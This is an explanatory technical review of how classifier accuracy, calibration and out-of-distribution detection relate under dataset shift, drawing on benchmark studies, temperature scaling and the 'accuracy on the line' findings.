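# Does a classifier's accuracy under dataset shift predict how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs?

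## Accuracy, calibration and outlier detection as three separate measurements

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might assign a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object, or an ultrasound scan to one of several organs. Its developers train it on labelled examples and test it on new examples from the same source. In use, it may receive images that are blurred, come from another camera, or show something that isn't on the list. In that last case, every class it could choose is wrong, and the useful output would be a warning that the input is unfamiliar. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of producing such warnings.

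People who choose between classifiers mostly compare accuracy, the share of test inputs labeled correctly, because nearly every published classifier comes with an accuracy figure. Researchers widely believe, and rarely question, that training a more accurate classifier automatically makes it better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, according to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026). Testing this belief takes experiments, and interpreting them requires distinguishing accuracy, detection and calibration, which is the agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right.

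### From features to probabilities

Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are neural networks. A network passes the input through a series of layers, and the second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers, called features, that summarise the input. The last layer then computes a number for each class, called a logit, which is a weighted sum of the features. Each class has its own weights, and a higher logit for "dog" counts in favour of dog.

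Logits have no fixed scale, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities. For a class k with logit zₖ, Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give it in the standard form:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum is over all known classes. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For example, logits of 5, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006, so the classifier predicts the first class with confidence 0.947.

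Softmax has two properties that matter for detection. First, its probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, with no share reserved for "none of these", so a picture of an unknown object still gets a full set of probabilities. Second, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 9 and 7 give the same probabilities as 5, 2 and 0, although each is higher by 7.

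### Covariate shift and semantic shift

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data and have the same classes. Dataset shift is any difference between that source and the data the classifier receives later. It takes two forms, which call for opposite responses.

Under covariate shift, the inputs look different from the training data but still belong to the known classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detection methods, gives the example of a blurry picture of a dog, which a classifier should still label "dog". Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes that are missing from the training data. The paper's example is a picture of a car given to an animal classifier. None of the classifier's labels is correct, so the system should flag the picture.

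Semantic shift can be visually slight. In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Those classes include the monarch butterfly but not the viceroy, a different species whose visible difference is one black line across the hindwing. Every classifier they studied labelled more than half of the viceroy pictures as monarchs.

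Researchers divide outliers into near ones, which resemble the known classes, and far ones, which barely do. For a classifier of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near, and handwritten digits and textures as far. Because ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied, they found it hard to separate near from far by meaning, and instead sorted the outlier collections by how well existing detectors performed on them. The near label in their ImageNet benchmark therefore partly reflects how hard the outliers are to detect.

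"OOD performance" has two meanings in this literature. Researchers who study blur, drawings and new cameras speak of "OOD generalization" or "OOD robustness", and they usually use "OOD performance" to mean accuracy on covariate-shifted inputs. Krumpl and colleagues use it to mean detection. A claim that accuracy predicts OOD performance can therefore be about labelling blurry dogs or about flagging cars, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. The terms "accuracy under shift" and "detection" avoid the ambiguity.

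### Measuring accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the fraction of inputs in a test set that a classifier labels correctly. The same classifier can have very different accuracy on ordinary test data (ID accuracy) and on covariate-shifted data (accuracy under shift). Most studies that relate accuracy to outlier detection use ID accuracy. Accuracy on outliers is not worth reporting, because outliers by construction belong to none of the classifier's classes and any label it gives them is wrong.

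Calibration concerns the confidence values. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8: if the classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the n test inputs into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, so that the lowest runs from 0 to 1/15. For each bin Bₘ one takes the share of correct answers, acc(Bₘ), and the average confidence, conf(Bₘ), and then averages the gaps between them, weighting each bin by the number of inputs |Bₘ| in it:

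ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

An ECE of 0 means that confidence and accuracy agree in every bin. The networks that Guo and colleagues tested mostly had values between 4% and 10% before any correction. Because the formula takes absolute gaps, ECE does not distinguish an overconfident classifier from an underconfident one. It also depends on the binning. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call this a major limitation and warn that ECE is less stable on small test sets.

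### Measuring detection

A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. If higher scores mean more familiar inputs, the detector flags inputs that score below the threshold and passes those above it. The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed outlier is compared with a false alarm, so researchers prefer a measure that doesn't require choosing a threshold.

That measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of true positives against the rate of false positives as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the more helpful reading. AUROC is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. For detection:

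AUROC = P(score of a known input > score of an outlier) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

Suppose three known inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two outliers score 0.7 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a known input with an outlier, and the known input scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring them all would leave it at 83%.

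AUROC in a paper on uncertainty may instead measure how well confidence identifies the classifier's own mistakes, which is easy to confuse with outlier detection. In that case, the two groups are ID inputs the classifier labels correctly and ID inputs it labels incorrectly, with no outliers.

A second measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positives (often written FPR95), uses a single fixed threshold. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define it as the share of outliers that pass when the threshold lets 95% of the known inputs through. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of known inputs that the system flags when it catches 95% of the outliers. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR95 generally differs, so its values are comparable only between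 papers that use the same convention.

AUROC and FPR95 can also rank the same cases differently. Liang and colleagues report results for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with the classifier's confidence as the score. On shrunken photographs of other objects, the AUROC was 70.4% and the FPR95 was 82.2%. On random noise, the AUROC was better, at 81.8%, but the FPR95 was worse, at 95.4%, about the same as the 95% expected from random guessing. The noise images scored below most of the known pictures, which raised the AUROC. But FPR95 uses a threshold that 95% of known pictures score above, and nearly all the noise images scored above it too.

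Neither figure reflects how common outliers are in practice. If 10 in 1,000 inputs are outliers, a threshold that passes 95% of known inputs produces about 50 false alarms, so about five in six alarms are false even if the detector catches every outlier. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much rarer than the other, and they also report a measure that adjusts for this.

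### Five detection scores

A detection result depends on both the classifier and the score used to detect outliers. Five scores are common in the literature, of which three use the outputs of the last layer and two use the features.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the classifier's confidence unchanged and treats a low top probability as a sign of a possible outlier. It is the oldest of the five and comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes MSP as a baseline that is still hard to beat. MSP can work even when a classifier is overconfident, as long as outliers tend to receive lower confidence than normal inputs. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence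 of 91%, but real digits mostly received even higher confidence, and the AUROC was 90%. MSP did worse with a network that tags parts of speech in newspaper text, separating newspaper text from weblogs with an AUROC of only 61%, though Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close to the training data.

The maximum logit is the largest zₖ before softmax. It reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Inputs with logits (5, 2, 0) and (12, 9, 7) have the same MSP, but their maximum logits are 5 and 12, so a detector based on the maximum logit gives the second input a much higher in-distribution score.

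Energy combines all the logits into one number. Roschewitz and colleagues write it as the negative of the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

energy = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Large logits make the energy low, and low energy indicates a familiar input. For the two inputs just mentioned, the energy is about −5.06 and −12.06. The three output-based scores are related, since taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives log MSP = maximum logit + energy. MSP therefore measures how far the top logit stands out from the whole set, while the maximum logit and energy also depend on the overall level of the logits.

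Mahalanobis distance works on the features, as Krumpl and colleagues explain in their overview of these methods. In its standard form, one first computes the average feature list μₖ of the training examples in each class, and a covariance matrix C that records how widely the features spread around those averages and which of them vary together. For an input with features f, the squared distance to class k is

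(f − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μₖ)

and the score uses the nearest class. Dividing by the spread means that a deviation counts for more along a direction in which training examples hardly vary. An input far from every class average is a likely outlier.

The k-nearest-neighbours score also measures distance between features, but to individual training examples rather than to averages. It is the distance from the new input's features to those of the k-th closest training example. A large distance means that few training examples resemble the input. The score needs no assumption about the shape of a class, but it requires storing and searching the training set's features.

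### Two classifiers with equal accuracy

Consider two imaginary classifiers, A and B, that each label 80% of known inputs correctly. Classifier A gives every input, known or outlier, a confidence of 0.80. Classifier B gives every known input 0.99 and every outlier 0.90. MSP is the detection score for both.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Confidence on known inputs | 0.80 | 0.99 |
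| Confidence on outliers | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| ECE on known inputs | 0 | 0.19 |
| Detection AUROC | 50% | 100% |
| FPR95 | 100% | 0% |

All of A's known inputs fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so its ECE is 0. But A can't distinguish outliers from known inputs, because all scores tie and any threshold that accepts the known inputs also accepts the outliers. B is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19, yet a threshold of 0.95 separates its known inputs from its outliers perfectly.

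Small changes to the numbers produce the other combinations. If A gave outliers a confidence of 0.50, its ECE would still be 0 and its AUROC would be 100%. If B gave outliers 0.999, its ECE would still be 0.19 and its AUROC would drop to 0%. If instead a fault scrambled B's labels until only 10% were right, its detection would stay perfect. This is possible because ECE is calculated from known inputs and their true labels, without any outliers, while detection AUROC requires outliers and doesn't depend on whether any label is right. Accuracy and ECE are linked, since ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between accuracy and average confidence, but classifiers with the same accuracy can still have very different ECEs.

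Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) give a similar example about a classifier's own mistakes in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, a companion to their study of detection. They imagine two forecasters of share prices. The first is right 95% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.95. The second is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who acts only on the second forecaster's 0.6 forecasts never loses. By the formula above, the first forecaster has an ECE of 0 and the second has an ECE of 0.40, so the forecaster that cannot tell its good predictions from its bad ones gets the better ECE.

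None of the three measurements, therefore, determines another by definition. If more accurate classifiers do detect outliers better, it is because of how networks learn from data, and experiments are needed to establish that relationship.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling shows the same independence in real classifiers, because it moves one measurement and leaves another exactly where it was. The method divides all logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, before softmax:

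pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities towards equal shares for all classes, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them towards certainty for the top class. One chooses T after training by minimising the usual training loss on held-out labelled examples. Mattei and Loureiro show that this search is easy because the loss is a convex function of 1/T. They also point out that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so a held-out set that is too small can make overconfidence worse.

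Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. The effect on ECE can be large. Guo and colleagues reduced it from 16.53% to 1.26% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, though it rose slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%, on a set of news articles. Their test data came from the same source as the held-out data, and good ID calibration does not reliably carry over to shifted data.

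The effect of temperature scaling on outlier detection depends on the detection score. Dividing all logits by the same temperature T does not change how inputs rank by maximum logit. Mahalanobis distance and k-nearest neighbours do not use the logits. With any of these three scores, temperature scaling can therefore improve a classifier's calibration without changing its detection AUROC.

MSP is less simple. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap Δ between the two logits:

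MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

At any temperature a larger gap gives a higher confidence, so all inputs keep their order and the AUROC stays put. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) contains a proof for the two-class case. With three or more classes each input has several gaps, one between the top logit and each of its rivals, and the order can change. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, work through an example with three classes:

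| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

If the top row were a known input and the bottom row an outlier, MSP would rank this pair correctly at T = 1 and incorrectly at T = 3. At low temperatures, MSP depends mostly on the gap between the two highest logits, because the other classes add little to the softmax denominator. That gap is only 0.1 in the bottom row. At high temperatures, MSP depends on the total of the gaps between the highest logit and each of the others, which is 2 for the top row and 3.1 for the bottom row. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images rank in a different order at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3.

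Researchers disagree about how much such reordering matters in practice. Rabanser and Papernot argue that it matters very little, because two inputs swap order only if their confidence curves cross, which requires finely tuned logits. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved ECE but hardly improved the ordering of right and wrong answers. Galil and colleagues compared 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling usually improved that ordering, mainly when the fitted temperature was below 1. The ordering tended to get worse when the temperature was above 1.

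The fine-tuning argument looks too strong, because a pair changes places whenever its crossing point lies anywhere in the range between 1 and the fitted temperature, and a large test set may contain many such pairs. The experiments are better evidence, and they tested different classifiers. But both concern a classifier's mistakes on ID data, so neither measures the effect on outliers.

Liang and colleagues made temperature part of ODIN, a method for detecting outliers. They tried temperatures up to 1,000, far higher than calibration would require, and chose the value that let the fewest outliers pass. ODIN also alters each input slightly to raise the network's confidence, which tends to rise more for known inputs than for outliers. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, the two steps together cut the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on one set of outliers. We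 can't tell from that figure how much the temperature contributed.

Careful studies therefore report the three measurements separately. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026), for example, reports classification results, ECE with 15 bins, and AUROC for detecting scans of other anatomy. It reports detection using confidence values from both before and after temperature scaling.

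### Comparing many classifiers at once

To find out whether two measurements go together in practice, researchers collect tens or hundreds of classifiers, measure both quantities on each, and compute a correlation. The usual choice is the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks. One ranks the classifiers by accuracy, ranks them again by detection AUROC, and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each classifier. With n classifiers and no ties:

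ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If four classifiers rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by accuracy and 2, 1, 3, 4 by detection, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and ρ is 0.8. Because ρ depends only on ranks, it can be 1 whether detection scores differ by thirty points between the worst and best classifiers or by a tenth of a point.

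The choice of classifiers can affect a correlation as much as the choice of formula. Across the 523 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues studied, ECE had a correlation of −0.44 with the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers. Lower ECE is better, so better calibration tended to accompany better separation. The correlation was −0.74 among the 33 ResNet classifiers, but +0.76 among 28 classifiers from the more recent XCiT family, where better separation tended to accompany worse calibration. ID accuracy and ECE had a correlation near zero across the whole collection, although most families showed a strong correlation, positive in some and negative in others. A pooled correlation between accuracy and detection can mislead in the same way, so it should be checked within groups of similar classifiers before anyone uses it to choose between two of them.

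## What happens to accuracy and calibration when the data shift

Most experiments on dataset shift keep the classes fixed and change only how the inputs look. In many of them, classifiers with higher ID accuracy also have higher accuracy under shift, and the relationship is sometimes regular enough to estimate accuracy under shift from ID accuracy alone. Calibration is less predictable. Confidence values that are reliable on ordinary test data can become far too high on blurred pictures or scans from another hospital.

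### A straight line between two accuracies

The best-known evidence on accuracy comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). Earlier researchers had rebuilt well-known image test sets by repeating the original collection procedure. Classifiers were noticeably less accurate on the new images, but their new accuracies fell almost perfectly on a straight line when plotted against the old ones. To test whether the same holds for other shifts, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to large neural networks, and plotted accuracy under shift against ID accuracy.

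They rescaled both axes with the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function Φ of the standard normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which stretches the scale near 100%, where further gains are hard to make. On these axes most of the results fit a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset

The table gives R² for several shifts. R² is the share of variation in rescaled accuracy under shift that the line accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1.

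| Training data | Shifted test data | Classifiers | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
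| Wildlife photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | Photographs from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs only | Photographs from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing the settings, shortening the training run or shrinking the training set (down to 1% of CIFAR-10) moved classifiers along the line but not away from it. Classifiers on the line still lose accuracy under shift, but their accuracy on the original data predicts how much.

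An R² this high is partly due to the wide range of classifiers, from very weak to very strong. Someone choosing between two good classifiers needs to know how far individual results fall from the line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, every classifier trained in the usual way on the ID data has an accuracy within one percentage point of the line's prediction. Even if they are right, two classifiers whose ID accuracies differ by half a point could rank in the opposite order under shift.

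### How the line can arise

Miller and colleagues reproduce the line in a simple mathematical model. There are two equally common classes. Inputs of one class follow a normal distribution around a point μ, and inputs of the other follow one around −μ, with the same spread σ in each of d directions. A linear classifier with weights θ chooses a class by the sign of θ·x. For inputs from the class around μ, θ·x has mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, so the classifier's accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). In probit terms:

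Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

The shift then replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and replaces σ with γσ. Repeating the calculation gives

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The last term depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with Δ. When the number of dimensions d is large, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so this term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d. What remains is a line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every linear classifier regardless of its accuracy. With a slope of 0.7, which Miller and colleagues use in a simulation, an ID accuracy of 80% implies about 72% under shift, and 99% implies about 95%.

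The line should fail when the derivation's assumptions are violated. One assumption is that θ is unrelated to Δ. If a network's pretraining data contain information about the shift, θ·Δ may not be small, and the network can end up above the line. Another assumption is that the shift scales the spread of the data equally in all directions. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, so adding equally strong noise in every direction violates this assumption.

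Miller and colleagues tested the prediction about noise on CIFAR-10. R² was only 0.44 when the noise was equal in all directions, but rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images. This is good support for one part of the theory. However, the model covers only linear classifiers on artificial data, and it doesn't explain why fog on the same images produces such a close linear fit.

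### Shifts without a line

Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, is the clearest exception that Miller and colleagues found. The task is to decide whether an image contains tumour tissue, and the shifted images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Among classifiers with an ID accuracy of 95%, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each classifier type's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

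Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed the same line as other classifiers on rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and on satellite images, but a different line on wildlife photographs. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints may help with photographs from new wildlife cameras, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly overhead.

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet. They evaluated the networks on 172 pairs of ID and shifted datasets, with the same classes in both datasets of a pair. In most comparisons between photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, higher ID accuracy clearly went with higher accuracy on the shifted data. On artificial pictures of car interiors, nearly all networks had almost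 the same high ID accuracy, but their accuracy varied widely on pictures of another car model. In one collection of wildlife photographs, accuracy at new locations either stayed low for every network or had no clear relationship to ID accuracy, but in another collection the two were clearly related.

Among the in-distribution (ID) measurements that Wenzel and colleagues compared, which included calibration and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, ID accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy under shift. The rank correlation between the two, averaged over tasks, was about 0.49. Accuracy on other shifted datasets from the same task was a better predictor. The researchers never found a pair of datasets in which higher ID accuracy systematically accompanied lower accuracy under shift, and they advised practitioners who want robust classifiers to concentrate on ID accuracy.

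### Higher ID accuracy with lower accuracy under shift

An inverse relationship between ID accuracy and accuracy on shifted data is easy to construct. Suppose one classifier relies on an object's shape, which indicates the right class in 90% of pictures, both ID and shifted. Another relies on the background, which indicates the right class in 95% of ID pictures but only 20% of shifted ones. Choosing by ID accuracy would select the classifier that relies on background, although it is far less accurate on the shifted pictures.

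Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove a similar result for linear regression. If a feature's relation to the correct answer changes enough between the two datasets, adding that feature reduces the ID error and increases the error under shift. They also looked for the effect in Camelyon17, using ten networks that the dataset's creators had pretrained with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, accuracy at the new hospital fell as ID accuracy rose.

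The ID accuracies in this experiment covered a narrow range, so the decline was sometimes hard to see. Teney and colleagues therefore trained more last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed those in each group to rely on different features. The resulting classifiers covered a wider range of ID accuracies. Accuracy under shift rose with ID accuracy in one part of that range and fell in another, which suggests that beyond some point, fitting the ID data more closely reduces accuracy under shift.

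Teney and colleagues attribute others' failure to see this decline to their choice of classifiers. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary last layers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the decline disappeared. The plot resembled the one Wenzel and colleagues had obtained for Camelyon17, with similar ID accuracies and widely varying accuracies under shift. Differences between the ten pretrained networks had hidden the trend within each network.

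The argument is convincing for Camelyon17, where the same results look different depending on which classifiers the plot includes. But it doesn't refute the clean linear trends in the table above, because Miller and colleagues also evaluated networks after every pass through the training data, on CIFAR-10, satellite images and other datasets, and those networks stayed on the line.

Inverse relationships also occur outside tissue images. Teney and colleagues found them to varying degrees on four of five further datasets, this time with standard training methods. On two of these, the point in training with the highest ID accuracy was often a poor choice for accuracy under shift. They say it's hard to estimate how common such cases are. They roughly propose that accuracy under shift rises linearly with ID accuracy when the shift is small, and that larger shifts weaken or reverse this relationship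 because more of the features that help on ID data become misleading.

### The type and strength of the shift

The same kind of shift can also be mild or severe. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes, then applied eight changes of style, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six kinds of weather or dust, each at five strengths. An automatic filter removed pictures that no longer showed the intended object. The final benchmark has 192,168 pictures, and a user study found that about 1% of them still showed something else.

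Dünkel and colleagues compared more than 40 classifiers, mainly by how much accuracy each lost relative to the unshifted generated pictures. The ranking of architectures was stable at every strength of the cartoon style. With the painting style, a standard vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) did better than the other architectures when the change was slight but worse when it was strong. Averaging over all strengths would hide this change in ranking.

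A classifier that starts with low accuracy has less accuracy to lose, so a small drop under shift doesn't mean that it is still accurate. But sometimes a classifier that is less accurate on unshifted data is more accurate under shift. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 91% on unshifted pictures to an average of 72% across the 14 shifts at their greatest strength. The accuracy of a large version of CLIP, a network that learned from captioned pictures, fell only from 87% to 82%.

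Among 16 classifiers trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, ID accuracy and accuracy under shift remained correlated for most shifts and strengths, but the slope of the fitted line varied with the type and strength of the shift. For the graffiti style, the line was steeper at the greatest strength than without any shift, so the same difference in ID accuracy corresponded to a larger difference in accuracy under shift. Together with the reversals for the painting style and for CLIP, this suggests that ID accuracy is most useful for comparing classifiers with similar training data under a mild shift, and less useful when their pretraining differs or the shift is severe. All the test pictures are artificial, however, and the image generator may have introduced other differences.

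### Calibration as the shift grows

A classifier can lose accuracy without becoming less well calibrated. If its confidence fell in step with its accuracy, its ECE would stay low, and users could see from the lower confidence that its answers were less reliable.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether this happens in what they describe as the first rigorous large-scale comparison of its kind. They damaged CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures in 16 ways, including blur, each at five strengths. They also rotated and moved handwritten digits, and scrambled some of the information in a dataset of 37 million online advertisements. On each kind of data they compared several ways of obtaining confidence values:

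- an ordinary network, with and without temperature scaling
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the predictions from many such runs
- an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from ten separately trained networks
- Bayesian methods, which learn a range of plausible values for some or all of the network's weights.

The table shows the ECE on shifted data for four of these methods. The median is the middle value across all the shifted versions of a dataset, and a quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

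| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertisements, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 9.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 11.3% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 10.0% |

Calibration got worse for every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling helped on images but left large errors under the stronger shifts, and on advertisements it made the median ECE worse. This is because the temperature is a single number chosen on ID data. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on ID data at this temperature, with accuracy and average confidence both at 90%. If blur reduces accuracy to 60% but average confidence only to 80%, the ECE is at least 20%.

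Ensembles of ten networks did best on images. Their greater capacity does not fully explain this, because Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in ordinary and dropout networks did not improve calibration under medium and strong shifts. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit. On advertisement data, however, the ensemble's median ECE was slightly worse than the ordinary network's.

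In the experiment on handwritten digits, all the methods lost accuracy at a similar rate as the digits were rotated, but their Brier scores differed much more. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so it reflects both accuracy and calibration. One of the Bayesian methods had the lowest ID accuracy but by far the best Brier score under strong shifts, because it was less often confident and wrong. Its advantage was limited to simpler tasks, and Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting the method to work on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

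### ID accuracy, ID calibration and calibration under shift

These experiments compare methods on a few networks. Wenzel and colleagues could use their 31,000 networks to ask more generally whether a well-calibrated classifier stays well calibrated when the data shift.

Wenzel and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to have lower ECE on ID data. They note that this agrees with *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), which they cite as finding that larger models are better calibrated even without correction. Galil and colleagues, however, found almost no correlation between accuracy and ECE across their whole collection of ImageNet classifiers. The difference in selection may explain part of the disagreement, since Wenzel and colleagues compared networks fine-tuned for the same task. A newer or more accurate architecture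 is therefore not guaranteed to be better calibrated, even on ID data.

ID calibration was also a poor guide to calibration under shift. Wenzel and colleagues measured how well each metric on ID data predicted the same metric on shifted data, and ECE was the least predictive. ECE on artificially corrupted images predicted ECE under shift somewhat better, and ECE on other real shifted datasets predicted it best. The relationship between ID calibration and accuracy under shift also varied by task, with better calibration accompanying higher accuracy on one set of wildlife photographs and lower accuracy on satellite images.

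Classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy may also be better calibrated in distribution and more accurate under shift, but we can't infer much about their calibration under shift from these two correlations.

### What improves calibration under real shifts

Differences between cameras, hospitals and populations are more complicated than artificial blur and noise. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks with more realistic shifts. Four tasks are medical: mammograms, chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and tissue images. The other four involve wildlife cameras, drawings of objects that the classifiers learned from photographs, and two collections in which the test pictures show different subgroups of the known classes. The researchers combined five training methods with a range of corrections applied after training.

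Without any correction after training, combining label smoothing with a penalty for predictions that put nearly all the probability on one class usually gave the best calibration under shift. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower value and shares the remainder among all classes. For networks trained from scratch, the combination produced the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. With a correction after training, no training method was consistently better than the standard one.

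Pretrained foundation models, such as CLIP and DINOv2, are large networks already trained on broad collections of data. Classifiers fine-tuned from them were better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers used. A separate comparison of network sizes indicated that the improvement came from pretraining, not size. A likely reason is that pretraining exposes a network to more varied conditions, so its accuracy falls less under shift and its confidence doesn't have to fall as far to match. The improvement was especially clear in the Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration. That fits this explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

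**Ensembles.** An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which lowers its confidence when they disagree. If three networks each give 90% to the same one of ten classes, their average confidence in that class is still 90%. If each gives 90% to a different class and spreads the rest evenly, the highest average probability is only about 31%. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members. Networks are likely to disagree more often on unfamiliar-looking inputs, and the ensemble's confidence then falls where its accuracy also falls.

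Roschewitz and colleagues found that temperature scaling each network before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while scaling the finished ensemble often gave better ID calibration. The same arithmetic helps to explain this difference. Averaging well-calibrated networks tends to raise accuracy and lower confidence, which leaves the ensemble somewhat underconfident on ID data. The lower confidence is useful under shift, but fitting a temperature to the finished ensemble removes it.

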